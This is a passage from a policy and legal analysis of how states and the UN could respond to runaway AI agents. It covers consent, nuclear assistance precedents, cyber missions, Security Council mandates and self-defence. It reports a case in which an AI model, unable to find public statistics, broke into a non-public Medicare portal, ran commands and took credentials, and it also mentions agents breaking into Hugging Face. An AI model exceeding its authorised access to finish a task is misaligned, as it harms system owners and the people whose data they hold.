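If B refuses, whether out of embarrassment or to protect other customers, C cannot rely on consent. C can offer better terms, such as having B's own officer approve each disconnection or limiting the team to copies of the disks. It can also ask A to cut the agents off from their model. To do more without B's consent, C needs another legal ground. If the agents belong to B's own intelligence service, B is very unlikely to invite C, so consent is least available against the targets that worry governments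 most.

Delay may be more common than refusal, and the law handles it no better. Silence is not consent, and no general rule makes it consent after a set time. A duty officer in B who wants to help may spend a day finding out which ministry can say yes. Naming that ministry in advance would take almost no effort and probably save more time than any change in the law.

#### When there are two governments

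Suppose two people claim to be president of B after a disputed election. One holds the capital and refuses access to the servers, while the other has the support of most foreign governments and grants access. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice accepted that a government can invite intervention but held that an opposition cannot. The court reasoned that little would otherwise remain of the rule against intervening in other states. The United States had been arming rebels against Nicaragua's government, so the court did not have to decide which of two claimants was the government.

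Lawyers have traditionally asked who controls the territory, but states have often accepted invitations from leaders who controlled little of it. In 2015 President Hadi of Yemen invited a Saudi-led coalition after rebels had driven him out of the capital, and the Security Council continued to treat him as the legitimate president. In 2014 Russia justified its action in Crimea by citing a request from Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who had fled Kyiv, but most governments did not accept this justification. It is hard to draw a rule from these cases, except the obvious one that broad international recognition helps.

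Control also matters in practice for the servers in B. The president who does not control the capital can sign a letter but probably cannot send anyone to the data centre, or promise that the other side's police will not arrest the visitors. The safest course would be to get both presidents to agree to one narrow act, such as disconnecting a list of machines, with a statement that neither agreement affects the dispute over the presidency. They might accept this even if they agree on nothing else, since both may want hospitals to keep working.

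### Three ways to ask for help

In some related fields, governments already have routine procedures for inviting intervention. None of the arrangements below was designed for runaway AI agents, but two could deal with the damage that agents do to a network.

#### The nuclear Assistance Convention

In September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, states adopted the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency. A state that needs help may ask any other party or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), even if the accident began outside its territory. It must specify the type of help it wants, as far as it can. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may decline.

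Before any accident, the parties to the convention tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend, and they name contact points. The convention also sets default rules for matters that would otherwise take days to negotiate, including reimbursement and the legal immunities of visiting staff. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the overall assistance on its own territory, and the assisting party chooses someone to supervise its own staff. Either side can end the assistance by written notice after consulting the other.

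Most of the practical experience comes from accidents with lost radiation sources. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died, and Brazil called in foreign doctors and radiation specialists. In December 2001 three woodcutters in a forest in Georgia warmed themselves beside two hot metal objects, which were highly radioactive parts of old Soviet generators. Georgia asked the IAEA for assistance. Foreign experts helped recover the objects, and two of the men received treatment abroad.

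An AI version of the convention could copy nearly all of this: a register of experts, a standard request and default terms for visiting teams. It would also inherit the convention's main limit, that teams may enter a state only with its consent. If a reactor is burning, a neighbour downwind can ask for help with its own contaminated fields, but nobody may go to the reactor unless the state where it is located agrees.

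#### Hunt forward missions

Since 2018, US Cyber Command, the American military's headquarters for cyber operations, has sent small teams abroad on "hunt forward" operations to search allies' networks for intruders. The partner government invites the team and decides which networks it may see. The two sides agree on terms before the team arrives. The team then works beside local staff, who usually remove what they find. The United States gets an early look at tools that its adversaries may later use against American networks, and it often publishes samples so that security companies can block them.

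One team worked in Ukraine in the weeks before the Russian invasion, starting in December 2021. Another went to Albania in the autumn of 2022, after Iranian hackers had disrupted its government services. General Timothy Haugh, who then headed the command, told Congress that it had carried out 22 missions in 17 countries in 2023.

Missions like these could help C's hospitals, but they have been planned deployments more than emergency responses, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face entered and left within three days. A government must also be willing to let a foreign military with close ties to an intelligence agency inspect its networks. If the agents came from an American company, the investigators would work for the developer's home state, which might have reasons to play down their findings. The host's permission also covers only its own networks, so Albania could not authorise the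 Americans it invited to enter computers in Iran.

#### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

Under the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which the Cyber Solidarity Act created in 2025, the Union selects private security firms in advance and signs contracts that oblige them to help when called. National cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams can ask for help on behalf of hospitals, power companies and other important bodies. The EU's own institutions and certain associated countries outside the Union can also ask. A request must describe the victim, the likely effects, the help needed and what the country has already done itself.

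The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve. The requesting authority must get a decision within 48 hours, though help may arrive later. If several countries ask at once, priority depends partly on how severe each incident is and how likely it is to spread across borders. The firm providing the help works under an agreement with the user, and the user reports afterwards on what the help achieved.

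The reserve has far less of a record than the other two arrangements, since ENISA took over its operation only in August 2025. When there are no emergencies, the firms can spend their paid time on preparation, such as testing networks for weaknesses. The procedure looks well suited to AI incidents, because the authority asking for help has to show only that a serious incident has occurred, not whether a criminal, a state or a runaway agent is responsible. But if the servers are in a country that has not consented, the firms have no more right to enter them than C has.

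### The Medicare breach

All three arrangements start with a request, and a government cannot request help with an intrusion it has not noticed. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it could not find them, it got into the non-public side of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

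The intrusion took place between about 4 and 5 in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past test runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email.

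Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was also unaware of the breach for roughly the first 55 days, but it then knew for 29 days without telling the agency. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

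The intrusion was over in about an hour, so no invitation could have stopped it, but prompt notice would still have helped a lot. The flaw let anyone send commands to the server without a password, and it was still there when staff tested for it almost three months later. Australia could have fixed it in June, called in its own signals agency or an ally to check for other damage, and asked OpenAI for its logs soon after the intrusion. OpenAI's agents also visited three other Australian health and crime statistics bodies, with less serious results.

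The email was incomplete as well as late. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the list of retrieved material it published at the end of September included credentials. The company may have learned more in between. A government deciding in the meantime how much outside help to invite would have relied on wrong information.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned to inform people early, even with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). That seems right for anyone who might need to ask for help, since checking a warning that later proves exaggerated takes an agency a few days.

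### Who should tell whom

OpenAI broke no clear duty by waiting to report the breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic conceded to the Australian parliament that reporting such cases is currently voluntary, and both would welcome an obligation, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* (2026). In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, and it plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027.

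The review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The risk of prosecution would give companies a reason not to report incidents that nobody else has noticed. One remedy is to treat companies that report in time more leniently. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026), an aggregator's summary of press coverage, indicates that the government expects to do this.

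Reporting rules in the developer's own country may not help a foreign victim. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days. But its definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably exclude a break-in at a statistics portal. Lieu's kill switch bill would send reports to the US federal government, and neither measure would oblige anyone to notify the Australian government.

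The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wants to close this gap with common reporting formats, secure channels for sharing information, early warning and a coordinated response across borders. OpenAI has offered something narrower, a task force with independent Australian members that will recommend better ways to notify and coordinate with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* (2026).

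Nuclear law offers a precedent for requiring states to warn each other. Sweden learned of the Chernobyl disaster when radiation alarms went off at one of its power stations two days after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted together with the Assistance Convention, now obliges a country to inform others "forthwith" if an accident on its territory may send significant radiation across the border. A similar AI treaty could oblige a home state to pass on a company's report to every affected state, at a contact point staffed day and night.

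The analogy is weaker on what should trigger the duty. Neighbouring states can measure radiation, so they will eventually find out if a government fails to report it. An agent's break-in may leave traces only in the victim's and developer's logs, and OpenAI had to search billions of test runs to find this one. If companies had to report every time an agent tried to gain unauthorised access, the contact points would receive more reports than they could handle. A workable trigger might be that an agent gained unauthorised access to a system in another country, or that the developer cannot rule this out within a few days.

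Notice to the victim also has to be separate from publication. OpenAI's disclosure policy puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". There is good reason to delay publication, and Canberra's own staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. Announcing a flaw before anyone has fixed it invites others to exploit it, but privately calling the server's owner does not carry that risk.

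Australia can enforce its planned law against companies that want Australian customers. A developer with no business there would have much less to fear from a fine if its agents ended up on an Australian server during a test, and the Australian government would depend on the developer's own government to tell it what had happened.

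## Authorisation by the UN Security Council

Orders from a home state and invitations from a host state both depend on the cooperation of the government concerned. If state B refuses to disconnect the servers from which AI agents are disabling hospitals in state C, the UN Security Council can order B to do it, or permit other states to do it without B's agreement. No other international body has both powers. The Council has never used them against an AI system, and would probably find it difficult to do so given the politics of 2026.

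### From a finding to the use of force

The Council has 15 members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a decision.

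The Council's coercive powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. Before using them, it must find, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these terms and no court routinely reviews the finding, so almost any situation can count as a threat to the peace if nine members agree and no permanent member vetoes the decision.

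The Council can then call on the parties under Article 40 to take provisional measures, which do not prejudge anyone's rights or claims. These would suit the first days of an AI incident, when nobody knows who is responsible. The Council could call on B to isolate the servers and preserve the disks, and on A to get the company's logs, without finding that either had done anything wrong. It rarely cites Article 40, but did so in 1987 when it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq.

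Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. These include the familiar sanctions, but also the interruption of rail, postal, telegraphic and radio links and "other means of communication". That wording dates from 1945 but fits the internet well. The Council could require every UN member to disconnect listed servers, block the agents' control channels, or stop its companies from renting computing power to a named group. These decisions bind only states, so each government would still have to order its own firms to comply, and some would lack the legal power to do so.

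A remote operation to delete the agents might also fall under Article 41 if it did no physical damage, because the measures listed in the article are only examples. The Council created a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, and the tribunal's appeal judges later found that Article 41 gave the Council this power, although the article does not mention courts.

If the Council thinks such measures would be inadequate, it can authorise force under Article 42, and it need not try sanctions first. The Charter's drafters expected states to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state did, so the Council instead authorises willing states to act. Under Article 53 it can also use regional organisations, which may not take enforcement action without its authorisation. The African Union, for example, would need a Council mandate to seize a data centre as an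 enforcement action.

### Whether an AI system can threaten the peace

The Council has applied Article 39 to several dangers that were not attacks by one state on another.

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373. The resolution treated international terrorism in general as a threat to the peace and ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. A committee checks compliance. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Council was expected to discuss militants' growing use of AI when it marked the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

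In resolution 1540 of April 2004, the Council required every state to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping others to do so. States therefore already have a duty to outlaw one of the worst kinds of AI misuse, in which a non-state actor uses a model to develop a biological weapon.

Some governments complained that in these two resolutions, a body of 15 states was legislating for every state. The Council could still do this again, for instance by requiring all states to have the legal power to shut down a dangerous AI system on their territory. This would help if B were willing to act but had no suitable law. However, neither resolution permitted anyone to enter another state's territory to enforce it.

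The closest precedent for loss of control is the Council's response to Ebola. In September 2014, it determined in resolution 2177 that the outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. There was no culprit, and the three worst-affected governments wanted help. The Council urged states to send doctors and supplies and called on them to lift travel restrictions, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or issue any orders. Such a finding can therefore serve mainly to alert states to a threat.

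Nothing in this practice requires a human enemy, so a situation created by an AI system could count as a threat to the peace. The obstacle would be persuading members that an incident is serious enough. A break-in at one statistics portal would not qualify, but agents disabling hospitals in several countries probably would, as would the internet-wide botnet that Amodei warned of. The Council also has an advantage over the American kill switch bill, since a threat can exist before anyone dies. But the early evidence might consist largely of a company's own test results, which members could reasonably want someone else to check.

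France has justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI makes it easier to get cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. This argument applies better to misuse than to runaway agents. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes UN members as divided on whether the Council should play any role in AI governance, and IPS Journal reports that many of the members who spoke in September 2026 did not want it to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. These are objections to the Council writing rules for AI, and they have much less force against a resolution to stop a particular attack.

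### How mandates limit action, and how states stretch them

A Council mandate permits specific acts for a specific purpose, and often for a fixed time. The states that carry it out are also the first to interpret it, which has twice caused lasting damage.

In November 1990, after Iraq had occupied Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 678. If Iraq did not withdraw by 15 January 1991, the resolution authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means", the usual wording for force, to enforce the earlier resolutions and "to restore international peace and security in the area". The permission had no end date. The United States and Britain relied on it again when they invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing that Iraq had broken the disarmament terms of the 1991 ceasefire and that this revived the permission. Four months before the invasion, in resolution 1441, the Council had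 found Iraq in "material breach" and warned of "serious consequences". But France, Russia and many others held that only the Council could decide to resume the war. The United States and Britain had sought a further resolution but dropped it for lack of support. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, later called the invasion illegal.

Resolution 1973 on Libya was drafted more carefully. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it, and five, including Russia and China, abstained. NATO's air campaign stopped the advance within days but went on for seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. NATO governments argued that civilians would not be safe while he held power. Russia and China, along with South Africa,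 which had voted for the resolution, thought the coalition had used a mandate to protect civilians to change Libya's government. That October, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason.

The Council's permission to fight Somali pirates is a better model for AI. Resolution 1816 of June 2008 let states enter Somali waters to repress piracy if they were cooperating with Somalia's government and it had named them to the Secretary-General. The permission lasted six months, and the Council renewed it repeatedly until 2022. The Council also stated that the resolution set no precedent in customary law. Somalia's consent made all of this much easier.

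An AI mandate would need even tighter drafting. Nobody may be able to prove that the last copy of an agent is gone, so a state authorised to "stop the AI system" could claim for years that the threat continued. A sensible mandate for the hospital case would list the servers by address, allow the named states to isolate them and remove the agents, forbid copying other customers' data, and expire after perhaps two weeks. If agents moved to a new server, the mandate could let those states add it to the list after notifying the Council, provided it was in a country the mandate already covered.

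The expiry date matters because of the veto. Ending a mandate that has no expiry date takes a new resolution, which any permanent member that supports the operation can veto. An expiry date lets a permanent member that opposes the operation block the mandate's renewal. Russia and China would probably insist on an expiry date after the 2011 intervention in Libya, and intervening states lose little by accepting one if the operation takes days.

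### What the Council did in 2026

The Council first discussed the risks of AI in 2023. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the members, as did the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

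Most of the speakers' requests were for preparation. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Stanciuc reported that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share warnings. Amodei proposed ways to verify what frontier models can do, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States could set up all of these without Chapter VII, but these measures would make a Council decision easier because ambassadors in an emergency would have shared terms and some facts.

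The United States rejected international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Indian Express reported that he wanted the Council to focus on sharing best practices so that countries could build their own expertise.

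China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep a technological monopoly, and he promoted open-source AI. China might therefore welcome a joint emergency procedure but resist measures against open-weight models, since many of the best are Chinese. Russia's position was close to the American one. Its deputy ambassador insisted that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that technology companies could not be left to protect the public (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

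RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting ended without an international agreement. Kratsios was objecting to permanent global regulation, so the American position is less of an obstacle to emergency action than it sounds. A government that opposes a world regulator might still vote to shut down a botnet attacking its own banks.

#### The Finnish-Norwegian proposal

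Two days earlier, Finland and Norway had launched the call for a new institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Others could still join, and by October IPS Journal counted Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries as supporters.

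The proposal only asks UN members to "explore" creating an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it neither sets up an agency nor defines the capability thresholds at which states would meet. People nevertheless often describe it as a proposal for an oversight agency, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). None of the Council's five permanent members was among the original signatories.

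An AI body that could verify a dangerous capability and report it to the Council would supply the neutral evidence the Council now lacks. The IAEA does this for nuclear safeguards. It cannot punish a state that breaks them, but it can report the state to the Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions. Any permanent member could still veto the Council's response to a report from an AI body.

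#### The November debate and the Washington channel

On 24 November Latvia, as Council president, led an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres told members that the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and he asked for a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). India warned about terrorists and other non-state actors misusing AI (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the Charter and existing international law were as relevant as ever (TASS, *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). Much of the debate was about AI in war and peacekeeping, so it had little bearing on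 a runaway system.

Talks between Washington and Beijing may matter more. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. By October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. If a swarm of agents appeared, the two governments, which can each veto a resolution, would at least have a way to compare what they knew before voting.

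### Five gaps in the Council's equipment

Two weeks before the September meeting, New York University published a report on how poorly the Council is prepared, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. It identifies five gaps:

- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
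- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm.
- It has not worked out what AI means for finding a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, for example in monitoring sanctions.

In the hospital case, the Council's lack of expertise would be the first problem. C's ambassador would claim that agents on B's servers were attacking hospitals, B's ambassador would deny it, and the other members would have to rely on their own intelligence services or on a company with an interest in the answer. Small elected members might have neither. The UN's scientific panel could explain how such agents behave, but it writes assessments and has no investigators to examine the servers.

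Attribution is less of a problem for the Council than for a state that wants to take countermeasures. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that linking an operation to a device may not reveal who ordered the operation, and that holding a state responsible requires a clear connection, such as control, funding or at least knowing tolerance. A state needs to establish that connection before taking countermeasures. The Council could order B to disconnect a server without establishing it, just as it could respond to Ebola without blaming anyone. It would need to know much more before imposing sanctions on B.

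The New York University report favours regular briefings on AI and better use of existing expert groups over a new Council body, because the permanent members would not agree on one. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, suggests an informal expert group on technology. Either approach would take little effort. So would a further step, in which the Council agreed on a standard form for reporting an AI emergency so that a first meeting need not begin with an argument about terms.

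The Council can act quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, but took almost four more months to authorise force. The agents that entered Hugging Face were gone within days. In an attack that short, the Council can realistically do little more than help with the aftermath. It is better suited to a harm that continues for weeks because a government refuses to end it.

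### The veto

Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and both countries can veto any resolution. They can veto action under Chapter VII even when their own conduct is at issue, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. Even that requirement has had little practical effect. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment against it in a case brought by Nicaragua, although eleven members voted for the resolution.

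The veto limits what the Council adds to a home state's own powers when that state is a permanent member. If an American company's model is causing harm from American servers, the US government can order the company to stop it, or veto a resolution that would require the government to do so. The same is true of China and a Chinese company, and the point applies even more strongly when the system belongs to a permanent member's army or intelligence service.

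The Council is more useful when the machines are in a country without a veto. If the agents came from an American company but were running on servers in B, the United States might well support an order to B, since the order would stop the harm and reduce the embarrassment. B's chances of avoiding it would depend on its allies among the permanent members. Russia protected Syria's former government by vetoing many resolutions, and the United States has done the same for Israel.

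The Security Council is most likely to agree on action against agents that have no operator, because every permanent member could be a victim, just as each felt it could be a target of terrorism in September 2001. The members would still disagree about whose specialists might enter whose networks, and a resolution that named the model might reveal more about its abilities than its home state wanted rivals to know. A resolution that required each state to remove the agents from its own territory, with outside help on request, would avoid most of these disputes, but it would leave the agents running wherever a government was too weak to comply.

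### Asking the General Assembly instead

When a veto blocks the Council, UN members can take the matter to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly created this procedure in its resolution "Uniting for Peace" of November 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking Council decisions on the Korean War. If the Council fails to act on an apparent threat to the peace because its permanent members disagree, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. Either nine Council members or a majority of UN members can request the session, and the veto does not apply to the Council's vote because it is procedural. The Assembly then needs a two-thirds majority to recommend collective measures.

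Under the Uniting for Peace resolution, the General Assembly can recommend armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not a mere threat to the peace. Most AI incidents would be threats at worst. A runaway model could hardly commit aggression, because aggression means an armed attack by a state.

The Assembly's recommendations are also not binding. In February 2022, after Russia had vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the Council voted to call an emergency session of the Assembly. On 2 March, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw, but it did not. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France vetoed Council action over their own attack on Egypt, but withdrew within weeks of the Assembly calling for a ceasefire and creating a peacekeeping force. American financial pressure on Britain was a major reason for the withdrawal. The peacekeepers had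 entered with Egypt's consent and left when Egypt withdrew it in 1967.

In the hospital case, the Assembly could recommend that states block traffic from B's servers, stop selling B computing equipment, and lend specialists to C. Governments can mostly do these things already, though trade agreements with B may prevent some of them from doing so. A Council decision would override those agreements under Article 103 of the Charter, but an Assembly recommendation would not. On the usual view, a recommendation also could not make it lawful for C to enter the servers against B's will. It would give C a public record that perhaps 130 governments wanted the agents stopped, and B's government would have to weigh that pressure against keeping one hosting customer.

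## Coalitions that act without an invitation or a Council mandate

Suppose B still refuses to disconnect the servers, a permanent member has vetoed a resolution, and ten governments decide to remove the agents anyway. Each of the ten still owes B a duty not to use force against it and, in most governments' view, a duty not to interfere with computers on its territory. A coalition can pool engineers, money and diplomatic weight, but it has only the legal powers that its members already had.

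No treaty states the rule in those words. The nearest judicial support comes from the *Nicaragua* case, in which the United States tried to justify its actions partly as help for El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* quotes the judges' answer that, even if Nicaragua had done everything the United States alleged, only those three countries could have taken proportionate countermeasures against it. The law of self-defence is more permissive, because the UN Charter lets other states help the victim of an armed attack, but the victim must ask for the help. Each member of the coalition therefore needs a legal ground of its own, or one that it can validly borrow from C.

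| Ground | What the coalition must show | What it can permit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack, under way or imminent | Force, as well as cyber and economic measures |
| "Unwilling or unable" (disputed) | An armed attack by a group in a state that will not or cannot stop it | The same measures, on the host state's territory |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by the state on the receiving end | Cyber and economic measures, but not force |
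| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril, and no other way to avert it | Cyber and economic measures, but on the usual view not force |

### Self-defence

Article 51 of the Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Whether disabling hospitals is an armed attack depends mainly on the harm to patients. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey of the legal positions that 27 of NATO's 32 members have published, individually or through the EU. These governments judge a cyber operation by its effects and count it as force if those effects resemble those of a conventional weapon. Many would also weigh severe economic harm. Most reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, but the United States does not distinguish between force and armed attack.

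Few of these governments would call it an armed attack if the agents locked patient records and delayed operations for a day, but most probably would if the agents altered drug pumps and dozens of people died. According to Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, most states accept that a cyber operation triggers the right of self-defence if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or does significant damage to property.

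Deaths from delay are harder to classify. In September 2020 a woman in Germany died after ransomware disrupted Düsseldorf's university hospital and her ambulance had to drive to another city. Prosecutors could not show that the delay killed her. States have also been cautious. In 2017 the WannaCry computer worm made English hospitals cancel thousands of appointments. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea, but neither claimed a right to use force in reply.

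C's claim to self-defence also depends on who directs the agents. Article 51 does not require the attacker to be a state, and since September 2001 many governments have relied on it against terrorist groups, but a runaway system may have nobody directing it. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice gave weight to whether the attacker had aimed at the United States in particular. Agents pursuing a badly specified task may not aim at C in that sense. C's claim is therefore stronger when a government or a gang directs the agents than after a loss of control.

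#### How imminent an attack must be

Terranova notes wide agreement that a state may act against an imminent attack, although the Charter's wording suggests that the attack must already have begun. The disagreement is over what "imminent" means. The classic test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to destroy a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

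C could meet that test if agents already controlled its hospitals' ventilators and someone had threatened to switch the ventilators off tonight, but not by pointing to a laboratory in B that might build a more dangerous model next year. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

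The requirement that an attack be imminent is hard to apply to AI. An agent can go from harmless to destructive in minutes, so a state that waits until an attack is imminent may have no time left to act. But if the ability to attack were enough to justify force, every large data centre would be a lawful target for some state.

Even with a valid claim, C may use only the force it needs. It cannot justify bombing a building in B if the company in A can stop the agents by cutting them off from their model. C must also report its actions immediately to the Security Council, and its right to use force lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace.

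### The "unwilling or unable" claim

If a gang in state B is behind the attack, force against its servers there is also force on B's territory, although B has attacked nobody. Some governments say the victim may act there anyway if B is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. They base this partly on the law of neutrality, under which a neutral state must keep warring armies from using its territory, and a belligerent may act there if the neutral state fails to do so.

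Terranova relies on a 2016 count by the lawyers Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks. They found that ten states had endorsed the claim explicitly, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Turkey and Israel, and that Belgium, Iran and South Africa had endorsed it implicitly. Most of the recent statements concerned the bombing of the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected. Russia had used the argument in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it insisted on either consent or a Council mandate. This record is too divided to establish a general rule, and states' positions follow their alliances closely enough to suggest that they do not rest mainly on legal grounds.

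The victim state also decides for itself whether the host state has failed, and nobody has to check that judgment. Terranova expects AI to make this worse, because the poorest countries are the least likely to have the specialists to stop an AI-enabled attack, and powerful states could therefore call them "unable" almost at will. The article's main remedy is to drop "unable" and allow force only where the host state is unwilling.

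This would disadvantage C less than it might seem. If B's police lack the skill to remove the agents, B can invite people who have it, and if B turns down competent help while patients die, it begins to look unwilling. A host without a functioning government is a harder case, since it can neither refuse help nor ask for it. Either way, the claim helps only a state that has suffered an armed attack or faces an imminent one, so C could not use it to justify sending aircraft over a theft of data from its hospitals.

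### Countermeasures

A careful remote operation may not need a justification as strong as self-defence, and on some views it needs none. Britain, with some American support, treats sovereignty in cyberspace as a guiding principle rather than a binding rule. Most other NATO members treat it as a rule but would not find a breach if the effects were negligible, according to ComplexDiscovery. A team that enters B's servers, deletes only the agents and leaves could therefore argue that it did nothing unlawful. B could reply that foreigners have no right to decide what runs on its machines, so it is safer for C to be ready to justify the operation as a countermeasure.

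A countermeasure must respond to a breach by B. The International Law Commission's conditions would also require C to keep it proportionate, end it once B complied, and normally warn B first. C could not use force. Australia and Ireland both state explicitly that countermeasures may not involve force, in national positions collected by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. A countermeasure can differ in kind from the breach, so C could respond to a cyber operation by suspending a trade concession.

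#### Finding a breach by B

If B's army runs the agents, the breach is easy to identify. A state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* explains. No court has decided whether the same is true of AI agents, but it would be odd if a government could escape responsibility by giving a soldier's job to software.

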